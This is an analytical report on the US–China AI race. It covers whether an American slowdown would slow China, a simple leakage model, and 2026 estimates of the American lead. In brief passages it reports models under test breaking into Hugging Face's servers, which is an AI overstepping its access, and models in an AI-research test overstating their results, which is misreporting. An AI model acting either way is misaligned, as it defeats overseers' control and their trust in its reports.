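Many of the people who warn about China make money if the US government acts on their warnings. The day after he attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* to tell the president that America must win the "AI War". According to Transformer, Scale had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, a software company whose chief executive makes similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essay, and the fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centers.

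AI developers mainly want lighter rules. When the White House asked for ideas for its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response. It used the rivalry to argue for more data centers, more government purchases of AI, and looser copyright limits on training data. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million. One of its purposes is to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority". Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with private information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

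None of this shows that the China argument is wrong. A company can profit from a true claim, and some people with no AI business to protect also accept the argument. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere. The companies also disagree about chips. Nvidia wants to sell them to China and Anthropic wants to stop it, and each says its own policy is how America wins. They can't both be right, so at least one is using the rivalry to argue for a policy that would hurt America's position.

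The critics have interests of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded research groups that shaped the Biden administration's policy of restricting China's access to chips.

Even warnings about the dangers of AI can help the large AI companies. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that American talk of existential risk makes large American companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, makes a similar point about Amodei's call for a slowdown, arguing that people should take it seriously, "but not as cover for entrenching US labs".

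If someone has a motive for making a claim, that is a reason to check it, especially when the claim is about something outsiders can hardly see, such as how far ahead the American labs are or how much Chinese labs copy from them. The motive matters much less for an argument whose steps anyone can examine.

### Is China in the same race?

The strongest factual challenge to the China argument is that China isn't racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, found that this story was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

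Chinese policy gives him a good deal of support. The AI+ Initiative never mentions AGI, and in November 2026 China's planning agency was still working on detailed AI+ plans for particular industries, according to Securities Times' *Planning Agency to Improve the "AI+" Policy System* (2026). The same agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that help everyone who adopts them rather than giving the first inventor control of the world. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which sounds far less dramatic.

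China's work on AI standards suggests the same. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) counts 49 standards for particular uses of AI, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and 29 for general matters such as data and security. An expert from a leading Chinese university told a meeting in Tokyo that there is some interest in AGI but it doesn't drive Party policy, according to Kulacki's *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025).

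Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to gather its scarce chips in one place, which a state trying to build AGI as quickly as possible would probably do. Chinese labs also have much less money than American ones. Zhipu, one of the best known, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

But China's spending is poor evidence of what it wants. Chinese labs can't buy enough of the best chips, and investors have less money to give them. A country in this position would concentrate on cheap, efficient models and practical uses even if its leaders wanted to build superintelligence, and its strategy could change if it got more chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, similarly told Transformer that the current strategy fits China's advantages, such as its strong industry.

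Some evidence points toward a race. In their March 2025 public threat assessment, American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, which is roughly the goal China's State Council announced in 2017. Losing that position would be a serious loss for the United States, but China's strategy isn't a plan to build superintelligence first. China could become the most influential AI power by selling good, cheap models to most of the world.

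The state also spends heavily. In the same month, the planning agency announced a venture fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan (some $138 billion) over 20 years for AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. *How to Respond to the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs?* (Zhou Yifei, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency's officials promised "extraordinary measures" to make decisive breakthroughs in key technologies. They also listed 136 major projects to put new technologies to use. Much of this effort therefore goes into industry in general, and it's hard to tell how much will help anyone build a frontier model.

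Chinese labs are more open about their ambitions than the Chinese government is. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026) reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet the superintelligence that might follow it.

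Chinese commentators also describe AI as a competition. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, Zhou Li (2026) wrote that all the major countries see AI as a way to seize the commanding heights of future development. He described an escalating contest between models and listed the tests on which Kimi K3 and other Chinese systems had beaten American ones.

China's government seems to want AI mainly for growth, industrial strength and control at home, while several Chinese companies want to build the most capable systems they can. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. The government's apparent aims seriously weaken the claim that Beijing has a secret crash program for superintelligence. Sam Altman reportedly made that claim to intelligence officials in 2017 as the reason to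 fund OpenAI.

The critics' evidence doesn't remove the worry about what the Party would do with a lead. If Alibaba built AGI for commercial reasons, the Party could still take it over. And Chinese companies might move faster if recursive self-improvement began to work, whatever the government had planned. But the evidence is directly relevant to what would happen if America slowed down. A government that mostly wants better factories has less reason to use the delay to sprint ahead than one in a desperate race, although it has no reason to wait either.

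### What Chinese officials say about the risks

In July 2026, Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries must keep improving their measures "to forestall loss of control". The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, and it collected statements that suggest China might cooperate. China's AI safety framework also contains a warning that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend", as Thorbecke (2026) noted in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*.

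On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng of China's planning agency announced that the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. According to Zhou Yifei, Wang promised safety standards covering AI systems from development to use and wanted companies to voluntarily report safety incidents and security flaws. The announcement was a statement of intent, because China had no single national AI law at the time, as Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) noted.

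The announcement wasn't a plan to slow down, either. Wang also promised transition periods before new rules apply, help with compliance costs, and "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test products under looser rules. iFeng's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026) presented these as ways to leave room for innovation. At the same press conference, another official predicted that the output of China's emerging industries could double by 2030. Still, China already regulates AI at home and is preparing to do more, which weakens the case of Americans who oppose safety rules on the grounds that China won't adopt any.

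*Qiushi* went further about two weeks later. Its essay *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the warning takes up about two sentences of a long essay, and some readers think it expresses the journal's view and doesn't signal a change in policy.

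Qing Yuan did not ask anyone to slow down. The essay blames "certain countries" for repeated export controls that split the AI supply chain and destroy trust between the major powers. It recommends starting with cooperation on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, but this cooperation would do little to keep a superintelligent system under control. Zhong had been more explicit in July on the same journal's website, where he wrote that the right response to the risk was to govern AI while developing it, never to refuse to develop it.

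Beijing's most immediate fears about AI are domestic. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power and the country's political stability, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026). That gives China's leaders a stronger reason to control what AI does inside the country than to limit how capable it becomes, since the Party also expects to use it.

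Chinese commentators saw both the American calls for speed and the calls for a slowdown that month as attempts to contain China. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst quoted by Qi, predicted that no company would really slow down and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". In Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University warned that safety rules should not become a way to lock in America's advantage. Both men were speaking to the state-run *Global Times*, which was unlikely to publish praise for Amodei.

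Their suspicion is understandable, however, because Amodei's combination of a limited slowdown and tighter chip controls looks from Beijing like a proposal to keep China behind. Security dilemmas are hard to escape because even an offer of restraint can look like a threat if it comes with measures against the other side. Rapley expects Chinese leaders to answer that Americans who fear their own AI are welcome to slow it down, and that China will carry on.

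## The case that the two countries' progress is linked

If America slowed down, China could progress only as fast as its labs can without new American models to learn from. In August 2026 the newsletter essay *America First* pointed out that two claims in the American debate, sometimes made by the same people, are hard to reconcile. One is that China might overtake America if America slows down, and the other is that Chinese labs have kept up by copying American models. If the copying matters that much, slower American development should slow Chinese development too, even without a treaty.

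In its paper on 2028, Anthropic argues that America should keep and extend its lead, and says Chinese labs are close behind partly because of distillation and their evasion of chip controls. Both claims can be true, because a lab might copy its way to within a few months of the leader and then keep improving without help, but more slowly. The dispute is about how much its progress would slow without that help.

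The essay appeared shortly after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down. International agreements take years, so a method that America could use alone would be very attractive. But the essay's author doesn't favor an immediate global slowdown, and calls the idea speculation without much evidence.

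AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the same month by a group that forecasts AI progress, is less tentative. It predicts that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. The group wants governments to slow AI down for safety reasons, so it has a reason to favor this conclusion. Arbel and Tokson also see the two countries' progress as linked, arguing that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have something comparable.

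### How one lab's progress reaches another

Much of the leakage is legal. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI, then a small lab, built on it and overtook Google, as Arbel and Tokson recount. Companies also release models for anyone to download. DeepSeek, for example, built some smaller versions of R1 on Llama, a model released by Meta.

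Competitors can learn a good deal from a company's products even when it publishes nothing about its methods. They can use a model and read its model card, which describes its abilities and test results. They can go further through distillation, which means using the model's answers as training data. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

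Companies also hire each other's researchers and question them about technical secrets. The AI Futures Project thinks all these leaks explain why the big companies in both countries stay within about a year of each other. But between the two countries, pay mostly draws researchers toward America. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

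Espionage is another possible link between the two countries' progress. Arbel and Tokson consider AI models easier targets than nuclear secrets because private companies keep them in networked data centers. They mention at least one known theft of data from a major AI company and suspect that others have gone unnoticed.

The knowledge that an approach works is the hardest thing to keep from leaking. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers had long suspected that extra computation at this stage would make models better at hard problems, but they didn't know how much it would help. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but anyone could see that o1 worked, so competitors knew where to put their researchers and chips. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model,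 R1.

Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. After Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes, in 1954, another runner did it within two months. Something similar happened with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Copying can also take less computation than inventing. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

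However, DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, a technique it had invented and published about seven months before o1 appeared, so R1 was not simply a copy. DeepSeek was already working on the problem and might well have built a reasoning model without OpenAI's example. It would probably have taken longer, but nobody knows whether the delay would have been two months or two years. The argument that the two countries' progress is linked depends on the length of that delay, which can't be inferred from the two release dates.

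Methods also travel from China to America. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1, and *America First* mentions several Chinese techniques that American labs have adopted. American and Chinese researchers also collaborate openly. Interconnected's *From Race to Co-opetition* cites a study of AI papers from 2022 to 2024 that found 12 percent were joint work.

Some technologies spread slowly to other countries. America has led in stealth aircraft for decades, and the West has led for as long in the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Arbel and Tokson attribute these leads to factories, capital and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. AI has some of the same protection, because a company that learns a new method still needs a large data center to use it.

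### A model of a leader and a follower

A small model makes the argument easier to check. Suppose that America gains *u* points a year on a capability index, a score that combines many benchmarks. China gains *c* points a year from its own research. It also gains *k* points a year from leakage for every point by which it trails:

American progress = *u*

Chinese progress = *c* + *k* × gap

China moves faster when the gap is wide, because it has more to copy, and slows down as the gap closes. The gap therefore settles at (*u* − *c*)/*k* points, where both countries move at the same speed. Dividing by *u* gives the lead in years, (1 − *c*/*u*)/*k*.

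Under this formula, as America speeds up, *c*/*u* approaches zero and the lead approaches but never reaches 1/*k* years. With a *k* of 1, America could become a hundred times as fast and still be less than a year ahead. The gap in points would be very large, but China would reach each American level within a year.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the argument. In case A, China copies heavily and does a modest amount of its own research. In case B, it copies half as effectively but does much more research itself.

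| | Case A: heavy copying (*c* = 6, *k* = 1.2) | Case B: strong research of its own (*c* = 10, *k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| America gains 14 points a year | America leads by 5.7 months | America leads by 5.7 months |
| America speeds up to 21 | 7.1 months | 10.5 months |
| America slows down to 7 | 1.4 months | China overtakes after about 17 months |
| America stops completely | China draws level after 8.5 months | China draws level after 6.7 months |
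| America stays at 14, leakage halves | 11.4 months | 11.4 months |
| Longest lead that speed alone can give | just under 10 months | just under 20 months |

America's measured lead at the starting speed is 6.7 points, or 5.7 months, whether China relies heavily on copying or does strong research of its own. But the best policy is very different in the two cases. If China copies heavily, America adds only 1.4 months to its lead by working 50% faster, and it can halve its speed without ever losing first place. If China does strong research of its own, working 50% faster adds nearly five months to America's lead, and halving its speed means losing the lead.

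*America First* is right that China would slow down too, but even with heavy copying, a slowdown would erase most of the American lead. A lead of 1.4 months at half speed is less than one point on the index, small enough that a single good Chinese release could eliminate it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, presents a more detailed model with the same structure, in which each country's supply of chips also grows and better AI speeds up research. Gan finds that a leader stays ahead only if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which corresponds to *u* being at least as large as *c*. He also shows that if the leader stops, a country six months behind needs more than six months to catch up, because it was relying on leaks and these run out as it gets close.

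### What the size of the lead leaves open

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argued that anyone considering a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be if America slowed down. They divided Chinese capability into what China produces at home and what it gets from the United States. *America First* had asked for a similar measurement, namely how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models.

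In the simple model, when the gap is steady, leakage supplies 1 − *c*/*u* of China's progress, or 57 percent in case A and 29 percent in case B. America could slow down by at most the same percentage without ever being overtaken. Dividing the share from leakage by the lead in years gives *k*, so a share of 57 percent and a lead of 5.7 months imply a *k* of 1.2. A good estimate of the share, together with the observed lead, would therefore settle much of the dispute.

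Gan took two estimates from the AI Futures Project, that America leads by four to eight months and that China would need about 12 months to catch up if America stopped. If both are right, leakage supplies between 58 and 94 percent of China's progress. In his detailed version of the calculation, the share starts at 81 percent, and America could then stay ahead while using less than 1 percent of its computing power to make its models more capable, compared with 50 percent at full speed. This result also depends on his assumption that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress. Gan presents the inputs as illustrative, and nobody has measured how long China would take to catch up.

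Proof that a Chinese lab copied something doesn't show that copying accounts for a high share of its progress. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that distillation from Anthropic's Claude was clearly part of how Moonshot built its model, but clearly nowhere near the whole explanation. He added that Moonshot would distill Claude even if it helped only a little.

In the model, for a lead of a given size, the more China depends on copying, the less America gains by going faster. That is awkward for officials who blame China's progress on theft. Halving leakage adds 5.7 months to the lead in both cases, which is four times what the extra speed adds in case A but only about a fifth more than it adds in case B. The lead of up to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for is out of reach in both cases, however fast America goes, unless leakage falls or China's own research slows. Anthropic's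 recommendations fit this well, since it asks for action on distillation and chips.

Very strict security would reduce leaks, but the AI Futures Project expects it would also slow the leader down. If a government moved AI researchers to an isolated military base and took away their phones, for example, many would quit. Milder measures, such as blocking fake accounts, would slow the leader much less but stop fewer leaks.

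Policy can also reduce *c*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, an interval expected to grow to 12 months or more if the company loses all access to computing power abroad. In case B, a fall in *c* from 10 to 6 would double the American lead to 11.4 months and let America slow down by more than half without being overtaken. Tighter chip controls could therefore make an American slowdown safer, but they could also make China less willing to join one.

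### How long a slowdown takes to reach China

An American slowdown would take time to affect Chinese labs, because they would still have the existing gap to close. If America cut its speed in half, China would gain about 11 points in the first year in case A and about 12 in case B, down from 14. The difference between heavy copying and strong independent research matters only later. A government that slowed its labs for six months and then looked for an effect in China might find very little, even if the link were strong.

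A complete stop gives America less than nine months in either case, so people who want a pause of several years can't rely on the link between the two countries to replace an agreement with China. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made this point in December 2026 in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response to Amodei's second essay on pacing. He expected that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thought international coordination was probably necessary.

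The idea in *America First* works better for a moderate slowdown, in which American labs keep improving their models but more slowly. Even then, someone would have to monitor China's progress. If Chinese labs needed American models less than expected, the gap would shrink faster than planned, and America would have to speed up again.

### Where the model is too simple

In practice, leakage depends partly on chips. Epoch AI points out that even if a lab instantly understood a competitor's new method, it might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would move on in the meantime. It also observes that the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. If they could just copy what works, they would need far fewer experiments. So chip controls might reduce *k* as well as *c*.

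Some of what China gets from the United States does not depend on how fast American labs progress. tilmanr and Schaeffer list smuggled chips alongside distillation and espionage, but a smuggled chip works just as fast after American labs slow down. In this model it belongs in *c*, and counting it as leakage would overstate how much an American slowdown would slow China. American coding assistants fall in between. If Chinese engineers use them, an American slowdown would deprive them of better versions but leave them with the present ones.

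China's own progress may also speed up. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy, which some observers call "fast follow", that begins with catching up in chip production. That would eventually make China less dependent on America, so a slowdown that is safe in 2027 might not be safe in 2032.

The model also assumes that *u*, *c* and *k* are fixed, which they wouldn't be if recursive self-improvement began. Even then, the limit of 1/*k* years would hold unless *k* changed. To break the limit, the leader would have to leak less, or the follower would have to become less able to use what leaks. A report by the research organization RAND describes how this might happen in the economy. The leading country would earn money from its AI, reinvest it and pull further ahead until its rivals couldn't catch up.

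On the other hand, being overtaken need not be permanent. In one of Gan's examples, America pauses for 36 months while China secretly continues. China passes the frozen American models, but America restarts and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Once China is ahead, it has nobody left to copy, and its own research is slow. America might also learn from the Chinese models, since Chinese advances can leak too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion because America would keep its larger supply of chips during a slowdown. He estimates that a leading American lab could do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one with equally good models. America could therefore give up some of its lead and rebuild it later, unless China did something irreversible while it was ahead.

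Finally, a capability index may overstate how well copying works. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but less well in general. China would then be further behind than its scores suggest, and would have more to lose if American models stopped improving. Some of what leaks would also be test performance, which matters less to national security than general capability.

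### Slower releases or slower research

"Slowing American AI" can mean releasing models later or developing them more slowly. *America First* suggests that American labs could coordinate to release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal progress nearly as much. China would then have less to copy, and the labs would keep their lead.

Delaying releases works well in the simple model. If China learns only from released models, each month American labs delay a release eventually adds a month to their internal lead. A six-month delay would raise that lead from 5.7 to 11.7 months in both cases. China would reach every later level six months later than it otherwise would, but would then advance as fast as before. Chinese models would end up no further behind publicly available American models.

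Companies already hold some models back. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and Parrack mentions a release that OpenAI cancelled in September 2026 because of safety concerns. Competitors can't distill a model they can't use, and if the company reveals nothing about it, they also get no proof that its methods work. Secrecy protects much less against spies or departing employees. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal it overnight, and he thinks labs will need government help to protect themselves against another state. He wants a slower pace of research partly because it would give labs time to put that protection in place.

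But pacing is meant to improve safety, and delaying a release does little about dangers inside the lab. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. If companies stopped selling stronger systems but kept building them at full speed, safety researchers would gain no time, and outsiders would know less about what the companies had built. Some delay is still useful because it gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get a new model.

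Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to trust each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyzes two companies that agree to hold back, when each can see only what the other has released. A longer delay between building a model and releasing it makes cheating more tempting, because a company that breaks the agreement can get further before its rival notices. Two governments would have much the same problem, with less access to each other's labs.

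The AI Futures Project therefore wants limits that cover internal models. Its simplest option is a temporary pause on all improvements to frontier models. Companies could still earn money by using all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. The public would then often get a model before its maker could use it to build the next one. The group likes this because it would give society more time to adapt, but it would also give Chinese labs months to distill the model before American labs could use it for research.

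*America First* aims to slow the frontier without shrinking the American lead, but a single policy is unlikely to do both. Limiting internal research reduces the danger inside American labs but gives up part of the lead. Holding back releases protects the lead but leaves most of that danger in place. A government could combine slower research with longer delays before release, and in the model a long enough delay would make up for the lost lead. American companies would then be selling AI systems much weaker than the best they had built, while Chinese companies sold the best they could make.

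## How large the American lead is and what keeping it is worth

American companies made the world's most capable models at the end of 2026. Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed that year range from a few weeks to nine months, largely because people measure different things.

### Measurements of the gap

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

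The US government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a similar method, which comes from the statistics of school exams. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The chance that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

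This chance is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty. The formula accounts for some tasks being harder than others, so it gives a fairer comparison than an average of test scores.

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated Zhipu's newer Chinese model level with an American model that was six months older. The lag in cyberattack skills alone was about four months.

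Then Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the American lead might have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The newsletter Interconnects more cautiously estimated that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months.

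In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) gives the most careful estimate for K3, a preliminary score of about 155.5 on Epoch AI's index. American models had passed that level roughly five months earlier. On another popular index, from Artificial Analysis, the analyst found a gap of only about six weeks.

Alvin Graylin, writing for Asia Society in the spring of 2026, put the American lead over China at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, but didn't explain how anyone had measured it.

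| Who measured, and how | Date | Chinese model | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average on its index | 2023–2025 | Best at each time | 7 |
| CAISI, its own choice of tests | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| DeepSeek, its own choice of tests | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 |
| CAISI, its own choice of tests | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
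| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimated size of the lead depends most on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind on the tests DeepSeek reported and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used private tasks, so developers could hardly have trained on them. On one of those two, which involves rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On a public set of high school math problems, they scored 96 and 99 percent.

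Easy tests make any two good models look alike. By CAISI's formula, if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. If DeepSeek's model solves a task 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 99 percent of the time, a gap of only about nine points.

In results Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests. But 24 of the 35 tested work with images or work as an agent, as scaling01 noted, and none covered cyberattacks or biology. On Epoch AI's set of very hard math problems, K3 still scored below a seven-month-old American model. Some critics accuse Chinese labs of training their models to do well on popular tests. That is hard to prove, but Moonshot itself admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two best American models, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese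 AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

The American lead sounds smallest when it is given as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", Business Today (2026) reported. In July, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 percent, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 percent for October.

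A small percentage gap in scores can correspond to a long delay. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored about 126 and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) about 152. GPT-4's score was only 17 percent lower, although AI improved enormously in the nearly three years between them. On that scale, 3 percent is about four months of progress at the recent pace, and 6 percent is about eight. The published percentages use other scales, so this conversion doesn't apply to them, but they don't show that China has caught up.

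The lead can also look different in points than in months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which have lately been Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. Both figures can be right, because four months is how long ago the leaders passed the followers' present level, while seven months is roughly how long the followers would need to reach the leaders' present level at the frontier's average pace. The second figure is larger if the leaders have just sped up.

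For people worried about what China could soon do, the time it still needs to catch up matters more than the usual measure of how far behind it is. K3 was only about five months behind by that measure, but scaling01 projected that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

The gap also looks smallest just after a Chinese release and then grows until the next one. American models passed K3's level in February or early March 2026, so by early December K3 was nine or ten months behind. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's later model a score of 166, some 10 points above the July estimate for K3. This comparison is rough because Epoch AI changed its method during the year (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). In late November Ahmed (2026), in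 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind as chip controls and action against distillation took effect.

All these figures leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's employees had been using a version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. The true American lead is therefore probably somewhat longer than the published one, although Chinese labs may have unreleased models too.

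The evidence from 2026 best supports an American lead of four to eight months for released models, which is shorter than US officials would like but much longer than the headlines about K3 suggested.

### Could a few months be decisive?

According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, the AI of a country five months ahead could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival's AI could. That would help a software company, but it is nowhere near enough to dominate the world. A lead of this size would be decisive only if it grew very quickly or if its holder used it for an attack that the other side couldn't answer.

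**Faster AI research.** The lead could grow through recursive self-improvement. If AI made American research ten times as fast, a lab could do in six months what would take five years at today's pace. If AI made research twice as fast, the lab would make one year of progress in those six months, which a rival could probably still survive.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

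If AI could do 46 percent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. The real effect is probably smaller, since long projects are harder than tasks of a few hours and somebody has to check the results. But the success rate doubled in seven months, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, although AI wrote most of the lab's production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements are hard to reconcile,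 and a company that sells AI has reasons to make the second one.

Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, ran a direct test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group sets for an employee.

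AI was already helping researchers a good deal in 2026, but it could not yet replace them at coming up with better methods, the work that would matter most for a runaway lead.

Progress may also get harder as models improve. The frontier on Epoch AI's index rose at a steady rate while labs used more and more AI in their research, and some of that extra help may only have made up for harder problems. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 put Fable 5.2 at 174, above the trend, but one release isn't enough to tell whether progress has started to accelerate.

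Chips and electricity set another limit. An AI that proposes a hundred promising experiments still needs chips to run them, and companies take years to build chip factories and power plants. Software can improve without new factories, so a sudden jump is still possible, but the hardware limit makes it less likely that a lab could speed up tenfold and stay at that speed. The limit also affects the two countries differently, since China is short of advanced chips but, according to Asia Society, adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined.

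A country with a better hacking model could launch cyberattacks before its rival had repaired its software. This is the most realistic way to use a short lead, and the American lead here looks substantial. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3, a Chinese model, completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. When the testers gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best models took full control in about 20 cases and K3 in none.

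But K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, which only a few American models had managed before. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A government planning to disable another country's power grid or missile forces would face both, and could not rehearse against the real target.

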